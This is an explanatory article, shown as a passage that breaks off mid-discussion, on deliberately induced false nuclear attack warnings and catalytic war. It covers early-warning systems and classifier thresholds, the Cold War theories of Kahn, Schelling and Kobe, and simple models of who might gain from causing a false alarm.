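# Deliberately induced false attack warnings and catalytic war

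## What is a deliberately induced false alarm, and what is catalytic war?

A deliberately induced false alarm is a warning of attack that someone causes on purpose when no attack is under way. Catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off. The two overlap when an outsider makes a nuclear-armed state believe that its rival has launched missiles, and that state fires at the rival, which did nothing. The outsider is the instigator, the state that receives the alarm is the warned state, and the state that appears to have attacked is the blamed state.

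The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. During the Cold War, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a major exchange. That never happened. Catalytic war and an induced false alarm can each occur without the other. An outsider could start a war with a real explosion disguised as someone else's work (a false flag), and an induced false alarm may do no more than distress the officers on watch.

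### From sensor to president

Most public detail about warning systems concerns the United States. US warning begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars, which track the missiles later in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the system that collects data from both and assesses whether an attack is occurring. That system checks for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, a rule usually called dual phenomenology.

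A ground station in Colorado turns the satellite data into event reports. In September 2025 the squadron there accepted new processing software, which Space Operations Command expects to make warning faster and more accurate.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction divides warning into three jobs. Detection means distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. Hayes concedes that newer procedures may have replaced the instruction but thinks the basic design still holds.

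*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes what happens after the alarm. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, look for confirmation from the other type of sensor, and join a conference that assesses the threat. If the conference finds a significant nuclear threat to the country, the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, considers a response. Most alarms are dismissed long before that. According to a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis cited by Hayes, the number of conferences that met to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold in the early 1980s, but only six events went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference.

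Regional warning protects troops in the field. Because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, its operators are instructed to put speed first, and they accept more false reports than strategic warning does. The two systems share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that an error in one could spread to the other. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that India and Pakistan keep smaller, more centralised command systems close to their political capitals, which raises concern about single points of failure.

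### Where a learned classifier may sit

Warning systems have long used automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations have used software with hand-written if-then rules for decades. To build a learned classifier, engineers instead give it many labelled examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them well. Engineers do not write its rules, and often nobody can state them afterwards. Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that an operator may have too little time or information to challenge a result that comes without an explanation.

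Such a classifier could be used in detection, to decide whether a flare of heat is a launch. It could also be used in discrimination, to tell one type of missile from another or a warhead from a decoy, which is a real object built to pass for something else. A third use is fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors into one assessment. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, reports that a US national commission on AI recommended the technology for early warning, launch detection and fusion.

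It is unclear how much AI is already in service in nuclear command and warning systems. Horowitz and colleagues expected in 2019 that cautious bureaucracies would not be early adopters. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI would be central to modernising nuclear command, but that humans would make the final decisions. Saltini and colleagues conclude that warning systems will use AI to fuse data, cut false positives and speed up confirmation, though they call this an assumption drawn from official documents. They also think it highly likely that integration has begun. Part of their evidence is the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons complex, but that work concerns research and evaluation, not the operation of radars or satellites.

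Chinese military researchers have published on this problem. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite several studies that use AI-assisted models to combine a missile's characteristics, as measured by several sensors, into one output. These studies don't show that such a system has been fielded. Richter and Tom also note that combining the data can make it hard to trace which sensor detected what.

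Any classifier trained to detect nuclear attack also has few examples to learn from. Messmer notes that little data on nuclear crises exists. No warning system has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so the training examples of attacks have to come from test flights, smaller wars and simulations.

### The threshold

A classifier of this sort typically gives each event a score and raises a warning when the score reaches a decision threshold that its designers choose. It can warn of an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative).

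In a hypothetical test, the software scores each of 1,000 events from 0 to 100. Ten are simulated attacks and 990 are harmless.

| Warn at a score of | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| 70 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 9 of 29 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 120 | 10 of 130 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 catches every attack but multiplies the false alarms by sixty. At the lowest setting, twelve warnings in thirteen are false. *Out of the Loop Again (2025)* raises the possibility that AI could reduce both kinds of error in nuclear warning. Better software might do that by giving attacks and harmless events scores that are further apart, whereas moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. The Strategic Command instruction makes the same point about human and automated warning together, stating that operators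 can adjust the relationship but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

The trade-off is worse in peacetime, when there are no attacks but harmless events continue. Hayes says a quiet shift at the Colorado station involves 6 to 20 missile launches. At the table's middle setting, where about 2 per cent of harmless events trigger a warning, 20 launches a shift would cause a false alarm every two or three shifts.

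A lower threshold also helps an instigator, because a harmless event has to change less before it counts as an attack. When a classifier uses many measurements instead of one score, the threshold becomes a decision boundary, which separates the inputs it labels "attack" from those it labels "no attack". Researchers have long known how to alter inputs so that they cross such a boundary, and they call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

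### Four ways to get a false alarm

Discussions of false warning tend to run together four things with different causes.

A technical false alarm comes from the warning system itself. In 1979 human error put a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Chambers and colleagues list both incidents.

A real event can be misread even when no equipment fails. The sensors detect something that did happen, and the warning chain misinterprets it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because, Messmer explains, sunlight had passed through clouds at an unusual angle. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were too few for a real attack and knew the system was new, so he reported a malfunction instead of an incoming strike. The case is close to a technical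 failure. Much of a warning centre's ordinary work is keeping such events harmless. The Strategic Command instruction, for instance, puts scheduled American and Canadian launches in a separate category.

A false alarm caused by a rival, the state that the warned state already fears, is deliberate. The rival may want to test or wear down the other side's warning system without wanting war. If war does follow, it is not a catalytic war, because the rival is fighting in it.

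Only a false alarm caused by a third party can be catalytic in the strict sense, because the instigator must be outside the war it hopes to start. Chambers and colleagues mention in one sentence that a third party might break into American warning systems and inject false information, and they judge the chance of a massive launch against no threat to be extremely low. The instigator must also intend to start the war, so a prank that started one by accident would not count. The Modern War Institute article uses the term more loosely, to include scenarios in which outsiders might "accidentally or inadvertently" drag two nuclear rivals into conflict.

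The rival and the third party can both use decoys, tamper with data, or spoof a sensor or data link, which means feeding it a false signal that it processes as real. Evidence about what rivals can do to each other's sensors is therefore relevant to the catalytic case, even though the motives differ. The four may look alike to watch officers for the first few minutes, and the officers could mistake a clumsy attempt at deception for a malfunction.

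### Hiding an attack and simulating one

Military deception usually aims to hide an attack. An aircraft with a weak radar or infrared signature is designed to produce a false negative. Decoys released alongside a missile's warhead serve the same purpose, though less obviously. The defender may mistake each decoy for a warhead, which is a false positive, but the aim is to get the real warhead through. The instigator of an induced false alarm instead wants the defender to see an attack when there is none.

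Most work on fooling sensors aims to hide a real attack, and defenders have often worried more about missing an attack than about false alarms. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were chiefly concerned with false negatives. A force that fears missing an attack has reason to lower its warning threshold, which would make a false alarm easier to induce.

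Simulating an attack and hiding one also present different obstacles. If people trust a warning only when two different kinds of sensor agree, a deceiver must fool both to simulate an attack but only one to hide a real attack. Success at hiding attacks is therefore weak evidence that simulating one would work. A simulated attack must also convince people who are asking why an attack would come now and in this form.

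### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. American officials usually say "launch under attack", and the terms vary enough that Chambers and colleagues use "employ before destruction" instead. The reasoning applies mainly to missiles in fixed silos. Submarines at sea are very hard to find and bombers can take off, but a missile in a silo may be destroyed if it isn't launched before the incoming warhead arrives.

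A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested a "fire on warning doctrine" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack postures into the war plan. Chambers and colleagues stress that successive administrations have kept the option while declining to rely on it. China may also be moving towards launch on warning. Richter and Tom report a December 2025 Pentagon assessment that Chinese radars and infrared satellites are partly meant to allow a counterstrike before the first detonation.

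Estimates of how long a US president would have to respond to a warning of a Russian missile attack differ, but all are very short. A missile flies between Russia and the United States in under thirty minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear risk, estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else. In that time, crews must identify and report the attack, and commanders must then explain the options. Another of its timelines leaves the president two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who campaigned against this rapid-launch posture, allowed at most ten in The Japan Times (2017). These estimates rest on assumptions about how fast each step would go.

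The short time available matters for an induced false alarm because the warning is proved false once the predicted time of impact passes without an explosion. A state that plans to absorb a strike before responding, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as the president's option to "ride out" an attack, has time to learn that the warning was false. Against a state that may launch on warning, the deception has to last only a few minutes.

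The false warning would also have to show a large attack. Chambers and colleagues argue that if only a few silos seemed to be under threat, a president would feel little pressure to fire at once, because hundreds of other missiles and the submarines would remain. The pressure becomes severe only when the warning shows a massive strike that looks likely to succeed. An instigator who wants a launch within minutes would therefore have to fake an attack of that size, with many missiles on consistent tracks, at a moment when the warned state's leaders could believe that their rival had chosen all-out war.

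## Where did the idea of catalytic war come from, and why did strategists set it aside?

American strategists came to fear catalytic war in the 1950s, and they usually imagined China as the instigator, according to Hayes's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018). China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964, so this was a fear about the near future. Arthur Lee Burns's *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959) was an early work devoted to the subject. The best-known account of the motive came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute. As Hayes summarises it, Kahn argued that the instigator would be the least damaged country at the end of the war and would therefore gain power relative to the two that had ruined each other.

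Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies and brought such arguments to the general public. In *Herman Kahn*, a digest of Kahn's nuclear writings, Wohlstetter (2010) highlights his argument that if each side could lose most of its forces to a surprise attack, even a minor crisis or accident might touch off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" and then a war. Kahn also expected new powers to appear that were "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

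Two years later, in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn sorted wars into four kinds: inadvertent, miscalculated, calculated and catalytic. As Wohlstetter summarises it, Kahn's example of a catalytic war was the First World War. Kahn's label was therefore looser than the definition used here, which requires the third party to want the war it sets off. Neither Serbia nor the assassins at Sarajevo were trying to make Germany and Britain fight.

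Kahn's most concrete scenario comes from an excerpt of the same book, *Some Problems in the Near Future*. Kahn (1962) imagined a country that finds two of its cities destroyed by missiles from submarines like the American Polaris boats. If several nations owned such submarines, the victim could not tell which had fired. Kahn added that an obvious suspect makes matters worse, because a third power then runs less risk in launching the attack. He thought suitcase bombs would let private groups do the same.

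Kahn also described the reverse trick, in which a large power seeking an excuse to disarm a small nuclear state could arrange the firing of one of that state's missiles, or fake it, and then punish the state for recklessness. He called these incidents "arranged accidents". As with an induced false alarm, the reported event may never have happened, but Kahn expected the large power to deceive onlookers, who would applaud the punishment, and it would not need to deceive its own warning officers.

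In nearly all these scenarios the instigator had a nuclear weapon, so fear of catalytic war was largely fear that such weapons would spread. Kahn speculated that if trade in nuclear explosives for peaceful uses drove the price down to about $100,000, a determined member of the middle class could save up for one. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a collection that became a handbook on the subject. He wrote that the two superpowers could already kill each other several times over and that the spread of weapons to other nations "only adds to the nightmare".

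### Kobe's matrices

In *A theory of catalytic war*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Donald Kobe (1962) tried to analyze catalytic war mathematically, using matrices (grids of numbers). Hayes lists five of them, for suspicion, retaliation, destruction, the utility of a catalytic war, and casualties, and says they defined the outcomes for each state.

The headings divide the instigator's problem into four steps: whom the victim will suspect, whether it will act on the suspicion, how much damage will follow and to whom, and whether the result is worth having. A made-up case with three countries shows how the steps depend on one another, though the numbers and the way of combining them are not Kobe's. Country C secretly sets off a bomb in country A, hoping that A will attack country B.

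| Step | If A blames B | If A blames C |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion: how likely is A to settle on this culprit? | 80% | 20% |
| Retaliation: how likely is A then to attack it? | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of that war (the two figures multiplied) | 40% | 18% |
| Destruction: who is ruined? | A and B | C |
| Utility: what is the outcome worth to C? | +30 | −100 |

A is less willing to attack B than to attack C because B can hit back much harder. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases A attacks nobody, and C neither gains nor loses. C's expected result is 40 per cent of 30 minus 18 per cent of 100, or 12 − 18 = −6. A calculating C would therefore not use the bomb. The casualties C counted would mainly be its own, from fallout for example.

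If A is only 10 per cent likely to blame C and 90 per cent likely to blame B, the chance of a war between A and B rises to 45 per cent, the chance of an attack on C falls to 9 per cent, and C's expected result becomes 13.5 − 9 = +4.5. With these values, C can expect to gain from the plan whenever the chance that A blames C is below one in seven. If A's retaliation would hurt C twice as much, that chance has to be below one in thirteen. Heavier punishment therefore discourages C, but it has no effect on an instigator who is certain that nobody will suspect it.

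Such tables are useful for showing which number matters most, in this case suspicion. They are much less useful for prediction, because nobody has the data to fill them in. They also treat the victim's response as a fixed percentage, when it is a decision that the whole scheme depends on.

### Schelling: accidents trigger decisions

*Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) looks closely at the victim's response. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where much American nuclear strategy originated, complained that novelists had described how an accidental war might start more explicitly than analysts had. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin hits Tel Aviv, Cairo bombs Washington, and an American with minutes to decide retaliates against Russia, probably by mistake. Schelling thought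 war started too easily in such plots. He admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, about an American general who tries to force his own country into war, because its climax shows two governments bargaining on the brink of war. He wanted to know what, apart from luck, separates an accident that leads to war from one that doesn't.

His answer was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident, a false alarm or somebody's mischief can trigger a decision, so governments must constrain the decisions that accidents might provoke as well as prevent the accidents themselves.

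Schelling then asked what a frightened government would weigh. It has some notion of how much it would suffer in a war that it starts, how much more it would suffer in a war that it fails to start in time, and how likely it is that war is coming anyway. He wrote no formula, but a simple one captures the comparison. Let *W* be the loss in a war the government starts, *D* the larger loss in a war the enemy starts, and *p* the government's belief that an attack is really coming. If it strikes, it loses *W* whether or not the alarm was true. If it waits, it loses *D* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Striking looks better only when *p* × *D* is greater than *W*, or in other words when

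*p* > *W* / *D*.

Suppose that *W* is 60 and *D* is 100, because an enemy who struck first would destroy most of the government's missiles. The government will strike once it is more than 60 per cent sure of an attack. If its missiles could survive a surprise attack, *D* might be only 65, and it would have to be more than 92 per cent sure. An instigator can change only *p*, by making the attack look real. The choice of weapons and where to put them determines how high *p* must be before the government strikes.

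Schelling thought mischief was dangerous only where striking first seems urgent. Otherwise, he found it hard to imagine how a false alarm or a moment of panic could push anybody into full-scale war. A government that loses nothing by waiting an hour can use the hour to find out whether war has really begun. But if each government knows that the other feels pressed to strike first, each has more reason to believe that an ambiguous signal is an attack. Vulnerable forces therefore make a government more likely to believe it is under attack, and they also reduce how certain it needs to be before it strikes.

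Military strength can therefore deter accidental war or encourage it, depending on the kind. The prospect of retaliation adds to *W*, so it still deters a government frightened by a false alarm. The damage its enemy could do by striking first adds to *D*, which gives the government a reason to hurry. This may not matter much ordinarily, because neither side expects a surprise attack, but an alarm changes that expectation.

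Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Critics of keeping American bombers constantly in the air said that it made accidents more likely. He granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that with some bombers safely airborne, the United States would be under less pressure to react to an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union, knowing this, could be less jumpy too. The same reasoning applies to induced false alarms. A country may suffer more of them than another and still be in less danger, if nothing forces it to act on them.

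Schelling was accordingly wary of relying on fast warning. Sensors that give a leader enough time to launch before the enemy's missiles land deter attack, and in that sense better warning can substitute for missiles that can survive an attack. But whenever the alarm sounds, the leader must either fire and risk starting a war by mistake or wait and risk losing the force. Schelling added that the leader might prove "too indecisive, or too wise" to act as quickly as a computer. Burying missiles or putting them to sea avoids this dilemma, and the enemy can see that it does.

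In the part of the article on mischief by a third party, Schelling proposed that Washington and Moscow prepare ways to reassure each other after an incident. Even if they never learned exactly what had happened, each could show that it wasn't treating the event as an attack. He was unsure about posting observers in each other's territory, since they could help an enemy find the missiles or notice when the missiles were out of action. He preferred a standby arrangement in which a government could invite foreign observers to see for themselves during an emergency.

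Even an alarm that failed to start a war could do lasting harm. Once two countries were on high alert, each would fear being the first to relax, and false alarms would be more frequent and more believable. Schelling therefore wanted the two sides to work out beforehand how to stand down together. If the scare had destroyed their confidence for good, he thought they might need to improvise drastic arms control within days, which would be possible only if someone had already thought it through.

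Schelling also argued that if the war began anyway, governments that suspected a mistake would have less reason for revenge and more reason to stop, so they would need forces and communications that lasted for hours or days after the first strike. He admitted that an enemy who expects a controlled response may find war less frightening. But he did not think this settled the matter, because a government that fears an instant, indiscriminate response has a stronger motive to strike first after a false alarm.

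### Why the worry faded

Schelling's argument became part of the case for forces that could ride out an attack, while catalytic war received less attention. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that discussions of nuclear war tended to add accidental and catalytic war as "afterthoughts". He thought the escalation of a limited war was by far the most important danger, so he was not arguing that catalytic war deserved more attention. Neither superpower could hope to escape unacceptable damage from retaliation, so he expected either to use its long-range nuclear weapons only under a sense of overwhelming danger, which he thought would arise only within a smaller conflict.

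If Pool was right, a false alarm on a quiet day is unlikely to start a war. The danger is greater during a limited war between the same two powers, because a false alarm could then set off a kind of escalation Pool described, in which one side strikes because it thinks the other is about to. To make this escalation less likely, he recommended "hardened and mobile slow-reacting weapons systems", much as Schelling had done. Kahn likewise wrote of instigators who might aggravate an existing crisis as well as ones who might start a war from nothing.

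Other strategists doubted that a government would mistake an accident for an attack. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a RAND study written after the Cuban missile crisis, Bernard Brodie judged accidental war less probable than some people supposed. He assumed that governments could usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack, and he called the assumption entirely reasonable. It is less reasonable for catalytic war, which he was not discussing. A stray missile or a faulty radar isn't designed to look like an attack, whereas an instigator will try to make the evidence as convincing as possible.

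Hayes gives a different reason for the decline. As China approached and then acquired a nuclear force, the United States and the Soviet Union could already retaliate overwhelmingly against any small state that tried to provoke a war between them. China then settled for a small deterrent force, and its nuclear rhetoric subsided after the Cultural Revolution. Hayes thinks the original fear also reflected a dismissive American view of how rational such a state's leaders would be. The fear's one lasting effect was to help persuade both superpowers to work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

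These explanations rest on the claims that survivable forces removed the need for haste and that the threat of punishment deterred instigators, but neither claim holds completely.

Submarines made it much less dangerous to wait before responding. But Schelling's condition for safety was that a country need not respond quickly, and the United States only partly meets it because it keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning.

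Schelling's remedy, survivable forces, also works better against induced false alarms than against the disguised nuclear attacks that dominated the debate in his day. Survivable forces give a government time before it must retaliate, which helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. After a false missile warning, that evidence does arrive, because no warheads land. In Kahn's submarine case, the two cities really have been destroyed, and a government could wait a week and still attack the wrong country.

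The threat of punishment deters an instigator only if the instigator expects to be identified. The superpowers' ability to destroy China probably mattered less than the fact that China couldn't rely on them to blame each other. Hayes points out that China soon faced two nuclear enemies that targeted its cities, so it had no good reason to assume that they would leave it alone in a general war, even if they misjudged how the war began. China's chance of ending up in a strong position among ruined rivals was therefore never as secure as Kahn's account assumed.

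Punishment is also a poor deterrent to a group that has no territory or a government that expects to be destroyed anyway. Kahn had both in mind, but his forecast of how many there would be was far too high. In 1965, as Wohlstetter's digest shows, he imagined that fifty or sixty inexperienced countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a year or two at some point in the 1980s or 1990s. Hayes counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2018. This shortage of potential instigators is probably an underrated reason why catalytic war came to seem remote. It is less reassuring about false alarms, because an instigator who tampers with a warning system doesn't need nuclear weapons.

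The absence of a catalytic war so far is little evidence that the danger is negligible. Hayes reports that analysts have put the chance of nuclear war between states at between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year, though he stresses that these figures have no objective basis. Even at 1 per cent, the chance of passing seventy years without such a war is about one half. Catalytic war would account for only part of that risk, so we would expect not to have seen one even if the danger were small but real.

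### The idea returns

Strategists never dropped the subject entirely. Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, wrote a chapter on catalytic war for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a collection about avoiding nuclear war. Hayes dates the revival of interest to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet collapse suddenly left several new states with nuclear weapons on their territory, India and Pakistan built nuclear forces in rapid succession, and North Korea did so more slowly. Evidence that terrorist networks were trying to obtain nuclear weapons added to the concern, and American and Russian officials discussed how to keep a third party's attack from drawing their countries into war.

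In 2010 Robert Ayson reviewed the possible links between a terrorist nuclear attack and a nuclear war between states. He concluded, in a passage that Hayes quotes, that the two "are not necessarily separable", but claimed only that it was "just possible" for the first to lead to the second. The terrorists may want only to destroy a city. If the attacked country then blames a nuclear rival, or if its military preparations frighten one, the effect resembles a catalytic war, although nobody intended it. This is closer to Kahn's use of the First World War than to Burns's interest in a rationale.

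The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" differently in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), to describe a posture in which a small nuclear state threatens to bring out its weapons so that a more powerful patron, usually the United States, will step in on its behalf. He applies the term to Israel, South Africa and Pakistan at certain periods. Such a state wants its patron to know who is asking for protection, whereas the instigator of a catalytic war wants two other countries to fight and has every reason to hide its part in it. Evidence that small states have used Narang's strategy is therefore not evidence that anyone has tried to start a catalytic war, although a patron that steps in could still find itself in a war it didn't choose.

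Hayes focuses on terrorism. He argues that inadvertent nuclear war is possible, though nobody can know how probable, and that terrorist attacks are perhaps the trigger that nuclear states can least control directly. He says these attacks can range from a credible threat to the spread of radioactive material to a nuclear explosion. He disputes the view that nuclear terrorism is beyond the ability of nearly all terrorist groups, arguing that a few already have the motive and possibly the capacity to obtain a nuclear weapon. He accepts that some readers will think he exaggerates a remote risk.

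Hayes also considers more countries than the writers of 1960, who had two superpowers and a troublemaker. In his account, the United States, Russia and China each target the other two, with smaller nuclear states and protected allies around them and few shared rules among them. After a terrorist attack, each government would choose its moves partly by guessing how the others would read them. A country that put its forces on alert to guard against a second bomb might look to a rival as if it were preparing to strike, which is the spiral Schelling feared, with more governments involved.

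Hayes argues that an attack of this kind would be most dangerous if it "ambushed" states that were already heading for war. One way it could then lead to nuclear use, he says, is if early warning systems fail, or somebody "trips" them, and this leads to launch on warning. James Johnson has since revived the concept of catalytic war with AI in mind.

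## Who would gain from causing a false alarm, and could they avoid blame?

An instigator runs two risks: the war may hurt it as well as its targets, and somebody may find out who started it. Kobe's matrices put these in separate grids. For an induced false alarm, one inequality can hold both. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm starts a war, *G* the instigator's gain from that war, *H* the harm the war does to the instigator, *q* the chance that investigators identify it, and *L* the penalty it then suffers. The attempt pays only if

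*p*(*G* − *H*) > *qL*.

Suppose an instigator thinks its alarm has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. It values the ruin of two rivals at 100, expects to lose 60 from fallout and reduced trade, and would face a penalty of 50 if investigators traced the alarm to it. Its expected gain from the war is 1 per cent of 40, or 0.4. Its expected penalty is 50 times the chance of exposure, so the attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.8 per cent.

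The numbers are only illustrative, but changing them shows which instigators have the most to gain.

| Case | *p* | *G* | *H* | *L* | Attempt pays if chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third state, as above | 1% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.8% |
| The war does it more harm | 1% | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0.2% |
| The penalty is heavier | 1% | 100 | 60 | 200 | 0.2% |
| The alarm is more convincing | 5% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 4% |
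| It wants a crisis, not a war | 20% | 5 | 0 | 50 | 2% |
| A group with little to lose | 1% | 100 | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| The rival that the alarm accuses | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 50 | never pays |

If a false alarm has a 1 per cent chance (*p*) of starting a war, 99 attempts in 100 fail. After a failure, the computers and logs are intact, and the investigators are alive and have time to work. The most likely outcome is therefore the one in which an instigator would find it hardest to hide. Trying repeatedly doesn't help much. It would take 69 attempts to have an even chance of starting a war, and with a 0.8 per cent risk of exposure each time, the chance of being exposed at least once would be about 43 per cent.

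### A third state

States have wanted their rivals to fight each other since long before nuclear weapons existed. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs so that she would be free to act. The political scientist John Mearsheimer calls this strategy "bait and bleed". Catherine could pursue it at little risk because a war in western Europe would do Russia little immediate harm.

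*H* is much larger in a nuclear war between major powers. Fallout and the collapse of trade would reach almost any bystander, and a nuclear-armed bystander might itself be a target, as China was in the 1960s. The state best placed to gain would be far from both powers, trade little with either, and be on nobody's target list. Few states fit that description, and fewer still could deceive a major power's warning system.

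A third state with more modest aims than war has a stronger reason to cause a false alarm. It might want to wreck a negotiation or keep two powers occupied with each other so that they leave it alone. In the table, an instigator that wants only a crisis gains a twentieth as much from success but can tolerate a higher risk of exposure, because a crisis is easier to cause and does it no harm.

### A group that wants catastrophe

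For a group that would welcome a nuclear war, *H* in the inequality is zero or even a gain, and *L* is small if the group has no territory to lose.

Few non-state groups would gain from a nuclear war. Hayes cites a 2011 count of more than 6,900 extremist, terrorist and other organisations, including protest movements and criminal gangs. The United Nations, the European Union and six major countries had blacklisted about 120 of them. Most of these organisations want something that a nuclear war would destroy. Hayes also borrows a distinction between opportunistic nuclear terrorists, who want to use whatever they have quickly for short-term gain, and patient ones, who will work for years towards a strategic blow. Making a warning system show a massive attack would take the patient kind. Attacking early-warning systems is probably beyond opportunistic and less sophisticated groups, according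 to the Modern War Institute article, which predicts that new technology will make it easier.

The need for secrecy is also a drawback for a terrorist group. A bombing brings publicity, and the group can claim credit the same day. Claiming credit for a false alarm before any missiles were launched would end the deception. If the group has a state sponsor, the threat of retaliation can still constrain it, because the sponsor may refuse to help with a plot that could bring retaliation on its own cities and army.

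### A direct rival

A rival has the least reason to cause a convincing false alarm, though it is the obvious suspect when an alarm turns out to be deliberate. The alarm would indicate an attack by the rival, so if the deception works, the warned state fires its missiles at the rival, even if the rival's role in causing the alarm stays secret.

A rival may want to cause false alarms even if they convince nobody to fire, because they can wear down the people on watch. Officers who have spent a month assessing nightly alarms will be less attentive to a real one, and their commanders may raise the warning threshold to give them some rest. Either change makes a real attack easier to miss.

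A rival planning a real attack may also want to discredit the warnings beforehand. In a hypothetical 1,000 days of severe crisis, the rival attacks on ten. The sensors detect nine of the ten attacks and raise one false alarm, so nine warnings in ten are real. If the rival induces nine more false alarms, only nine warnings in nineteen (47 per cent) are real. In the earlier example based on Schelling's argument, a government with vulnerable missiles would strike once it was 60 per cent sure of an attack. That government would act on a warning before the campaign but hesitate after it. The campaign therefore makes each alarm less likely to start a war, although it adds to the number of alarms.

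Or the rival may hope to provoke an embarrassing response. If the warned state closes its airspace, fires interceptors at nothing or puts its forces on alert, it looks reckless to its allies and its own public. Sometimes the response is useful as a pretext for fighting. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, cite the account of Daniel Ellsberg, a former American defence official, that US naval patrols returned to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. By that account, the US government used real ships, not a false alarm, to seek a fight it expected to win. No government could expect to win a large nuclear war.

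All of these aims call for a small alarm, but a third party that wants war has to fake an all-out strike. So if investigators find that a massive attack was faked, the state that appeared to launch it probably wasn't responsible.

Even small false alarms can lead to war. Suppose a campaign of them is worth 5 to the rival if it works, and it works half the time, for an expected gain of 2.5. Suppose it also carries a one in 500 chance of a war that would do the rival 1,000 in harm, for an expected loss of 2. The campaign is then barely worth running, provided the rival loses nothing if it is exposed. If a crisis doubles the risk of war, the expected loss rises to 4 and the rival should stop. But the rival would benefit most from discredited warnings during a crisis, and it can only guess at the risk.

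### How a provocation works

Kobe took the victim's response as given, but Baliga and Sjöström (*American Economic Review*, 2012) analyze it. They ask when a third party could push two leaders into conflict just by sending a public message.

Each leader chooses between a hawkish action, which could mean anything from mobilising troops to going to war, and a dovish one. Hawkish action has a cost, *c*. A leader who is hawkish while the other is dovish gets a benefit, *μ*, from the advantage. A leader who is dovish while the other is hawkish suffers a loss, *d*. If *c* is 40, *μ* is 20 and *d* is 60, one leader's payoffs are:

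| | The other leader is hawkish | The other leader is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Choose hawkish | −40 | −20 |
| Choose dovish | −60 | 0 |

This leader wants peace if the other does and war if the other does. The deciding factor is *b*, the leader's belief that the other will be hawkish. Hawkish action is better when

*b* > (*c* − *μ*) / (*d* − *μ*),

which is 20 / 40, or 50 per cent. If surprise brought no advantage, *μ* would be zero and the rule would become *b* > *c* / *d*, the same comparison of losses that faced Schelling's frightened government.

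Leaders differ in *c*, and each knows only their own. Some are so averse to conflict that they stay dovish whatever happens, and some mind it so little that they are always hawkish. Moderates do what they expect the other leader to do. When *d* is larger than *μ*, as here, hawkishness on one side encourages it on the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements.

The third party is an extremist with influence in one of the countries, A, who wants A's leader to be hawkish and the other country, B, to be dovish. The extremist also knows how hawkish A's leader really is. Everybody knows what the extremist wants, and the extremist loses nothing by sending a message, but Baliga and Sjöström show that others can still respond to it.

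In their analysis, a provocation makes B more hostile, which the extremist dislikes, so the extremist provokes only if this also changes what A's leader does. That happens when A's leader is a weak moderate, who would otherwise stay peaceful but will turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader knows this and so expects A to turn hawkish after a provocation. B then turns hawkish too, unless its leader is dovish in all circumstances. A's leader expects that reaction and turns hawkish, although nobody has believed anything false.

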